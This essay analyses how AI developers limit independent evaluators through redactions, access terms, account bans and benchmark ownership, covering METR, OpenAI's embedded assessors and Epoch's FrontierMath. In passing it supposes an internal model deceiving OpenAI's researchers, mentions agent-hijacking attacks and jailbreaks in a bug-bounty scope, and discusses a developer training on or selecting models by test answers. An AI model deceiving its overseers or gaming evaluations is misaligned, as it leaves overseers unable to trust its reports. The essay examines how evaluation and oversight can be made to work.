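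METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling this roughly two rather than less than two.

METR was right about this. If the 1.97 estimate were the only evidence, and its errors were normally distributed with a standard error of 0.3, the probability that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would justify a lower probability but not the impression that the question was settled. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a reasonable best guess, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

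METR was able to read the private version, notice that it expressed less certainty than the public one, and tell people. Anthropic redacted heavily and could presumably have removed this comparison too, since it relied on non-public text, but it allowed METR to publish it even though it made Anthropic look bad. This is the best evidence in the case that an evaluator can correct a developer that holds a redaction right.

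Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff whom thezvi quotes, went further than the review. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing risks from its models, she wrote that it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the redactions concern a question with consequences under Anthropic's own rules. An outsider who wanted to hold the company to those rules would need more than METR's word, because Anthropic could respond with evidence that only it and METR have seen.

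### Anthropic's reasons for redacting so much

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, gave a longer defence on the day of publication, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. Besides commercial sensitivity, he cited the risk that explaining the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call.

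The commercial reason is easy to believe, because Anthropic competes with companies that would like to know which research paid off. NDTV also reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. But a commercial reason isn't enough to decide how much the public should know about a serious risk. Most companies would prefer to keep the causes of their success private, whether or not those causes are dangerous.

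McCandlish's safety argument is stronger. METR is worried that AI development is accelerating. If Anthropic published the methods behind its own acceleration, rivals could copy them, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. It would be odd for an evaluator with that concern to insist on publishing them.

This argument is stronger for methods than for quantities, such as how much of the speed-up came from AI or how close the company is to running short of computing power for experiments. Brinsa reports that METR was able to publish its subjective estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, so Anthropic evidently didn't treat every quantity as secret. But some quantities would help rivals too. A competitor that learned a particular kind of training was still yielding large gains would know where to spend its money, even without learning how Anthropic did it.

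Anthropic may well have been right about many individual redactions, but the roadmap argument becomes stronger as the finding becomes more alarming. If Anthropic had found a way to make its research ten times as fast, the evidence would be more useful to rivals, and Anthropic would have better grounds for removing it. A developer following this argument in good faith could therefore publish plenty of evidence when its progress is ordinary but very little when the public most needs to understand what is happening.

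Brinsa objects that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". McCandlish, who had access to the evidence, gave the verdict some support by saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But he isn't independent, because he works for the company under assessment, and investors may well see fast progress as good news.

Thezvi infers from the redactions that METR was implying it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but it goes further than what METR said. METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations. Someone who disagrees with thezvi could just as easily suppose that the hidden evidence weakens the case, and neither could show that the other is wrong.

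A second evaluator can test a conclusion even when some of the evidence is unpublished. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that an evaluator with full access would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. METR's report of a doubling should raise the reader's probability to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If a second evaluator studied the same evidence, made its mistakes independently of METR and also reported a doubling, the probability would rise to about 87%. If the second evaluator disagreed, the probability would fall back to 30%.

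Anthropic could arrange such a second opinion under an NDA without publishing anything that rivals could use. Each additional evaluator would increase the risk of a leak, but the company already accepts that risk with METR. Thezvi favors giving the full report to the US Congress and endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The advantage of a subpoena is that Anthropic would not choose who saw the evidence.

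McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions, and that it planned to publish its own analysis within weeks of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic would again decide what to include. Unless METR or someone else with access reviewed it, readers could not tell whether the company had left out evidence against its conclusions.

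### What remains of the veto

The arrangement took away two important parts of a veto. Anthropic could not keep METR's assessment secret, and could not hide that it had removed evidence on which the findings depended. It also doesn't seem to have used redaction to delay the report for long, since METR published it a week after the assessment ended.

Anthropic may still have had the power to block a conclusion. METR said it was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but the terms it described let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", and a conclusion drawn from confidential data is arguably non-public too. On the strictest reading, METR was guaranteed only the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and that METR's findings depended on that material. If Anthropic had redacted a conclusion, readers would have known that it existed but not what it was.

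Anthropic has since offered better terms to METR's embedded evaluators, whose work McCandlish describes as separate from this assessment. Reuters reported that Anthropic says it cannot veto that team's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. A promise like this protects the conclusion, which a redaction statement can't do.

Even with that promise, a developer keeps a veto over any finding that is inseparable from a secret. An evaluator could report that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but not that a secret training technique is the main reason. A government may need the explanation in order to respond. For example, if the redacted analysis showed that computing power for experiments was the only thing likely to slow Anthropic down, limits on computing power might be an effective policy. People outside the company can't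 debate that policy properly if they are told only that METR saw no significant bottlenecks.

The developer also keeps considerable influence over how convincing a finding is. Most people will take a warning less seriously if they can't see the reasons for it, and a company that disagrees with the warning can call it unsupported while withholding the evidence for it. Anthropic didn't do this, and McCandlish largely agreed with METR. But a developer that wanted to discredit its evaluator could use the same redaction right to do nearly as much damage as a veto.

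Evaluators can reduce this power by agreeing beforehand on what a developer must put in place of each redacted passage. A sentence such as "Anthropic removed a chart of experiment costs, which made us more confident that computing power is not a bottleneck" would reveal little to a rival, but readers would learn what kind of evidence was missing and how it affected the evaluators' conclusion. METR tried something similar with its table, but the developer had the right to redact the descriptions too.

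A redaction statement also depends on a report being published. In its pilot earlier in 2026, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with them had influenced that choice. A company that can leave quietly can keep a damaging finding from being published without redacting it, so METR would have no redaction to disclose.

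## Control through access to models and data

An evaluator with a full right to publish can still have little to report if the developer withholds damaging evidence. METR has argued that outside evaluation is limited more by developers' willingness to share access and information than by METR's own capacity.

Even if a contract lets an evaluator publish whatever it likes about an unreleased model, the developer can still withhold the model's training records, refuse to share the next model, or end the relationship after the first unfavourable report. None of this breaches the contract unless the contract also guarantees access.

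The risk of losing access can discourage publication even by an evaluator that cares only about informing the public. As a rough calculation, suppose the evaluator expects to carry out *n* more evaluations with a developer, each worth *w* to the public. Publishing a harsh finding is worth *v*, but raises by *q* the probability that the developer ends the relationship. The evaluator should publish if *v* is greater than the expected loss, *qnw*. If *v* is 10, *w* is 4 and *q* is 0.5, it should publish if it expects two more evaluations, because the expected loss is 4, but not if it expects six, because the expected loss is 12.

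A long relationship with a developer can make an evaluator more cautious. The remedy is to make it less likely that the developer will withdraw access after a harsh report, for example by guaranteeing access for two years whatever the evaluator publishes. Being well known also protects an evaluator. People would notice if a developer dropped METR after a harsh report, but they might never hear that it had dropped a small evaluator.

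### What METR accepts in return for access

Developers won't share an unreleased model with people who might talk about it, so METR gives developers detailed assurances of confidentiality. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, staff sort information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The levels also cover information about METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding.

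When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

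Most of these rules do the public very little harm, but one could hide a refusal of access. METR warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something. The rule is sound, because if staff said no whenever the answer was no, people could take a refusal to answer as a yes. But a journalist who asks an employee whether a developer has withheld its newest model will get no answer, and the public won't find out unless METR announces it officially.

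The policy restricts METR's staff more than METR itself. Staff may make specific comparisons based on public information, such as that one company's model scored higher than another's in METR's tests. Outside official communication, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to doing some task. They should also be careful about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside information. METR can therefore still raise an alarm, as far as its agreements allow, but its employees can't do so alone.

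METR also has to protect its computers, so it allows only approved applications on them, restricts most services to approved devices, and commissions security tests or audits at least once a year. A university research group might struggle to match this, so developers have a defensible reason to limit deep access to a few organisations.

### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). As a first step, he proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would continue from one model to the next. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training, according to his description quoted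 in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic's own reports, however long, were not enough on their own, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the idea was good and that OpenAI would adopt it too. A week later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

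On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. Reuters reported that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture (the design of their neural networks).

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share it after an internal review if the matter is important enough. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, the risks that a model will pursue goals its developers didn't intend.

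In exchange, the six have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves few colleagues who can check the team's reasoning. If another METR project found evidence that contradicted the team's findings, the contradiction might go unnoticed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test models and their safeguards. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

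### What OpenAI's assessors can see and publish

OpenAI took two months to announce its own programme. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The published terms for Apollo and Transluce are detailed enough to compare with Anthropic's:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Timing |
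|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; narrowly defined redactions | Started by 15 October 2026 |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow access for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Under way in October 2026 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, pre-approved employees | Two reports; redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Four months |
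| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Results on released models only; redactions | Six weeks from early December 2026 |

METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

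These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi observes that none of the assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators.

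OpenAI answered that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies promised in that accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The four assessments may well satisfy the accord, but Altman had promised more.

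Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said that in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, since Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer. Balesni may have a grievance, but the published terms support his complaint.

The most worrying restriction in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that such a model deceived OpenAI's researchers, the public report would have to leave that out. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. It could act on a warning, but outsiders wouldn't know whether it had received one.

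Another of Transluce's terms would be worth copying. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and will tell the public what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers would then know about some of the evidence that Transluce never saw, but not about documents that it couldn't request because it didn't know they existed.

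### Talking to employees

Interviews with employees can reveal such documents. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But by her count, only two of OpenAI's assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and Apollo's terms show how much control OpenAI keeps over those conversations.

OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is useful to an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but does little to help an engineer who has noticed a problem and doesn't want management to know who reported it.

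According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired Balesni and two colleagues for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to assessors.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the system's records. If those records are outside its agreed access, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can report it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

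OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting some rule here, since an employee can be wrong about a system that another team runs, and an evaluator shouldn't present a casual remark as established fact. But an accuracy review would deal with that. Apollo could attribute the claim to one employee and print OpenAI's denial next to it, so that readers could weigh the two.

### Who can end the access

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about independence. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

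Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiners, while an AI company can presumably choose and remove its evaluators unless a law requires the access.

How easily Anthropic could end the arrangement is not public. Amodei has called embedded evaluators permanent, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) uses the same word. But Reuters, which reported METR's publication rights in some detail, did not report whether Anthropic needs a reason to end the arrangement or how much notice it must give. Transluce has not said whether OpenAI can withdraw its approval of a staff member halfway through the pilot. Outsiders know these terms from announcements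 and news reports, which may omit important parts of the signed agreements.

The answer matters more for a permanent evaluator because permanent access raises *n*, the number of future evaluations at stake in the calculation above. If Anthropic can end METR's access at will, METR has more to lose from a harsh report than it did when it tested one model at a time. METR has much less to fear if Anthropic can remove the team only for a serious security breach and someone outside the company decides whether one occurred.

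A developer can decline to arrange another assessment after a short pilot, so it doesn't need a removal clause. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. The pilot should end around mid-January, so Transluce may be writing up OpenAI's weaknesses while it negotiates its next round of access. METR's second assessment at OpenAI also depends on the two agreeing on a scope. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to make a good impression.

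None of these evaluators has to give in to that pressure, and METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reporting while relying on its cooperation. But a developer could remove much of the pressure by agreeing to the next round of access before it sees the first report. Transluce's agreement has a more modest protection. It lets Transluce appeal disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, so the team under review doesn't make the final decision.

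### Testing without the developer's consent

Evaluators don't need special access to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. An evaluator can run its own copy, choose its own tests and publish without showing anyone a draft. The developer can't take the copy back if it dislikes the results. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without special access in early 2025, and published a further report on DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models that June. It has listed no evaluation of this kind since then.

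Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models cannot be downloaded, but an evaluator can test a released one through an ordinary account, without signing an NDA or getting its report approved. Another researcher can then open an account and repeat the test, for example to check a finding that the model lied in 5% of conversations. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat tests of the unreleased models in METR's November 2026 assessment.

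An evaluator with only a customer account can test a model only after release, when it is too late to delay the launch. The evaluator can't see training records, internal incidents, or more capable models that the developer is already using internally. If a model refuses to help write malicious software, an outside evaluator also can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter is hiding a skill that someone could later use by bypassing the filter.

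Internal and external testing are most useful together. An evaluator working inside a developer can test a model before release, and outsiders can repeat some of the same tests once the public can use it. If the results differ a lot, either the model changed or someone made a mistake. Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to repeat the tests, so they can also check the work of internal evaluators who may have become too friendly with the developer.

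### Account bans and the safe harbour proposal

Researchers who use an ordinary account are still bound by the developer's terms of service. These commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to attempt, and the developer can respond by closing the account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. He opened another account to continue, and Midjourney banned that one too.

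In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal and technical safe harbour. Companies would promise not to take legal action against people who test a model in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. They would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. For example, a company could let universities or another independent body vouch for researchers, or give researchers a fair way to appeal against a suspension. The group argued that companies' own access programmes were not an adequate substitute, partly because the programmes weren't independent of the companies' interests.

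Researchers need both a promise not to sue and protection from account bans. If a developer only promises not to sue, an automated system can still close a researcher's account after 3,000 conversations when the study needs 10,000. Protection from bans alone does little for researchers who can't afford a lawyer.

The main difficulty is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Vetting applicants would reduce this risk, but it gives whoever does the vetting power over who gets access. An independent body would be better than the developer, which would again be choosing its own evaluators.

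OpenAI offers part of the legal protection through its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*. The company treats good-faith research on security vulnerabilities as authorised under US computer crime law, promises not to sue over accidental violations, and waives terms of service that would interfere with the research. But researchers must keep the details of any vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which it "aims" to do within 90 days.

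A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account can therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish in exchange for legal protection. OpenAI also withdraws that protection from anyone who reports a vulnerability while threatening to make it public, so a researcher can't respond to a long delay by setting a deadline. If a flaw exposes proprietary information such as source code, the researcher must stop testing, delete any local copies of the information and report the flaw, which protects OpenAI's secrets but can leave the researcher without the evidence.

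A waiting period makes sense for a flaw that OpenAI can fix, but it makes much less sense for a finding such as how often a model misleads its users. OpenAI may have no quick fix for that, and users would be better off knowing in the meantime.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a programme that pays researchers for reporting safety problems in its products. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the programme covers attacks in which hidden text takes control of an AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. This rule excludes an attack that works on 20% of attempts, even though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people would succeed against about 200.

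The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as ChatGPT giving dangerous biological information. Researchers can apply to join, but OpenAI decides when to hold a campaign and which harms it covers.

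## Evaluations and benchmarks paid for by developers

A developer that pays for a test can end up owning it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a contract under which OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a small set that Epoch was still preparing when it published this account. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and its written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

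Epoch had a stronger right to publish than METR did in 2025, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its posts. But Epoch couldn't tell readers who had paid for the test.

Before Epoch reached an agreement with OpenAI, the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot and Epoch had approached several potential funders. OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money.

### How OpenAI's role became public

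Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and the best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. Much of the benchmark's appeal was that the problems were new and unpublished, so a model could not have learned the answers from the internet. Journalists reported that this kept AI companies from training on the problems.

Epoch had asked OpenAI before the announcement for permission to name it, but didn't get it until shortly before the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December and said the model had solved 25.2% of the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch acknowledged the connection in a footnote to an updated version of its paper, thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not mention in the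 footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen the solutions.

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed NDAs to keep the problems secret, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors. OpenAI, the developer most likely to benefit from the solutions, had a copy of them. According to the complaint, most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch would use their work.

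Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder, particularly for the mathematicians' sake. Epoch's fuller account, published later that month, showed that Epoch was partly to blame. The contract barred it from naming OpenAI but allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project, and it had told only some of them.

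The contributors had reason to care, because a mathematician might write problems to help the public see how fast AI is improving but refuse to write them for a company that wants to speed it up. A developer with its own copy of a test can run it on hundreds of experimental models and keep whatever changes raise the score. Without a copy, it has to send Epoch a model and wait for the result, which is too slow to guide daily research.

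Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. That promise doesn't clearly rule out using the problems to choose between experimental models. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. If so, OpenAI restricted its use of the data more than its agreement required, but the statement covered only those two models. Outsiders could not check either the statement or the verbal promise.

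Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. He believed OpenAI had deliberately tried to look closer to human-level AI than it was, but the evidence didn't establish that. His demand that OpenAI explain its business arrangements and any competitive advantage was still reasonable, because no rival had received the problems.

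### The problems OpenAI wasn't supposed to solve

A holdout set is a group of test questions that the evaluator keeps secret from the developer. If a model does much worse on the holdout than on the other questions, the developer may have trained the model on the answers to those other questions, deliberately or by accident.

Epoch's staff gave conflicting descriptions of the FrontierMath holdout. Besiroglu implied that a set OpenAI had not seen already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch then clarified that OpenAI would own the holdout's 50 problems and receive the questions but not the solutions.

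In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that this was not a holdout at all. He pointed out that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, so could OpenAI, which could even pay the people who wrote them. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who sees the exam in advance and hires help to prepare the answers.

Romer was right that the arrangement wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat. At an illustrative price of $2,000 per solution, OpenAI could have bought all 50 for $100,000. But withholding the solutions protects against accidents, because a researcher can't carelessly include them in the training data if the company doesn't have them. Accidents are probably more common than fraud that requires several outside mathematicians to keep quiet.

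A small holdout also can't detect modest cheating. Suppose a model can solve 25% of FrontierMath problems and has never seen the answers. If Epoch tests it on 250 ordinary problems and 50 held-out ones, the two scores will differ by chance by up to about 13 percentage points in 95% of cases. A developer could therefore inflate the model's score on the ordinary problems by several points without creating a suspicious gap.

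Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch AI (2026), in its impact report for 2025, says that two of these are public and 20 are in a holdout, which leaves 28 other private problems. A model that can solve half the problems could, by luck, have scores on the two private groups that differ by about 29 percentage points. Running the model several times would reduce this uncertainty only slightly, because most of it comes from having so few problems.

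### What happened when Epoch tested o3

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch independently assess o3. Epoch published its assessment on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The released model scored about 10%, below the 25% that OpenAI had claimed in December. The gap made headlines, including Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025).

Epoch offered some innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer. It might also have used different problems, since the November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 and Epoch used a later version with 290.

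If the later version contained all the problems in the earlier one, the different selection of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if the model had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored about 16% (45 out of 290). The rest of the gap would have to come from differences in the model, how OpenAI ran it, or luck. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another well-known benchmark, had tested o3 before release and found that the public version was a different model.

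Epoch's result makes the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI deliberately cheated, look less likely. A model trained on the solutions to most of these problems should have scored far higher than 10%. But the result doesn't rule out cheating with the version OpenAI demonstrated in December, which outsiders could no longer test.

The result is also good evidence that Epoch could use its right to publish in practice. Epoch published a score that embarrassed OpenAI, even though OpenAI owned the problems, had paid for them and was still a client.

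Secrecy about the contract nevertheless did lasting damage to OpenAI's own claim. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and mathematics, still called the o3 result "somewhat controversial" because of OpenAI's funding and access. OpenAI may well have reported its December score honestly, but few people outside the company could confirm it, and the concealed contract gave outsiders a reason to doubt it.

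### How ownership affects other developers

OpenAI owns a test that Epoch also uses to evaluate rivals' models. Under the original contract, Epoch could test those models but needed OpenAI's consent to show the problems to their developers. Google, for example, couldn't read a question to check whether its model had lost points because of bad wording unless OpenAI agreed.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, including seven from Tier 4. Removing problems can change a score substantially. If a model had solved 20 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, and none of the seven that Epoch removed, its score would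 rise from 40% to about 47% without any improvement in the model.

A developer that can read the problems is well placed to help everyone by spotting errors, but it is also the only developer that can argue for removing particular problems its models fail. Epoch's client list includes a 2026 project for OpenAI called "FrontierMath Data Audit". Neither the list nor Epoch's correction notices say whether this was the same review. If it was, readers should know what part OpenAI played in deciding which problems to change.

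Epoch can still test a rival's system fairly without handing over the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch tested a Google system on Tier 4. Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time.

Google's system had an advantage, however, because Google set no limit on how much text it could generate or how often it could call a model, while Epoch's usual procedure cuts a model off after one million tokens. Google disclosed the difference in the paper, but a newspaper that printed only the two scores could have misled its readers. Epoch lists this test among its engagements with Google DeepMind. A client that can choose favourable test conditions can improve its score without influencing the evaluator's grading.

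### Whether Epoch kept its promises

After the controversy, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. Outsiders can check the public promise more easily, and Epoch has mostly kept it.

Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for Tier 4 and has exclusive access to some of its problems, and it refers readers to a conflict of interest statement. The May 2026 notice about errors mentioned OpenAI's support for the project but not its access to the problems.

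Epoch changed the arrangement for its next benchmark, Open Problems. Epoch alone owns this benchmark, which tests AI systems on problems that no mathematician has solved. The pilot announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, opens by disclosing a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Epoch also sells access to the verifiers, which are programs that check proposed solutions, and promises every buyer the same terms. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer by the full launch in July 2026.

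This design removes the worst problem with the first contract. No developer can obtain the solutions in advance because nobody has them. A buyer can still run a verifier on its experimental models, but its rivals can pay to do the same.

Buyers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem if a verifier accepts a solution, and they share the right to publish it. Epoch's terms mention no similar duty to report failures. If a company made 1,000 attempts and succeeded once, the public might hear only about the success. Epoch partly makes up for this by testing leading models itself, with four attempts at each problem.

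Epoch's disclosure is less complete for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, including a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved two problems in the official test, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. The computing for all of Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for its official run.

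Neither the announcement nor the benchmark's methods page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), names who paid for that computing. Epoch refers readers to a separate paper for full details. If Epoch covered the cost from its general budget, it had no sponsorship to disclose. But OpenAI must have provided access to the unreleased model, so readers will wonder whether it also provided the computing, which the announcement could have clarified in one sentence.

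Epoch kept the official score of OpenAI's Astra at 3% and explained that the better results from additional attempts did not follow the benchmark's rules. It also published the code, and anyone can read the problems, so no developer has privileged access to this test.

| Benchmark | What OpenAI paid for or received | What Epoch has disclosed about it |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, original 300 problems | Ownership, and most solutions | OpenAI's support in December 2024; ownership and access in January 2025 |
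| Tier 4 | Commissioned the problems; exclusive access to some of the FrontierMath set | Funding and access |
| Open Problems | Bought access to the verifiers | The purchase, Epoch's ownership and the Schmidt Sciences grant |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Not stated in the announcement | The use of an unreleased OpenAI model and the cost of computing |

The promise to contributors is harder to assess because outsiders don't see what Epoch tells mathematicians before they begin work. Contributors would have to confirm what they were told.

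### How much developers pay Epoch

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists its clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and the purpose of each project. The list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Before accepting a client, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also prioritizes work that will become public, but allows exceptions, such as advising governments on sensitive topics. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

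The list gives amounts for nearly all the large donations, such as the $22.7 million that the foundation Coefficient Giving granted in October 2026. It gives none for the work that Epoch does for clients, so readers can't see what OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

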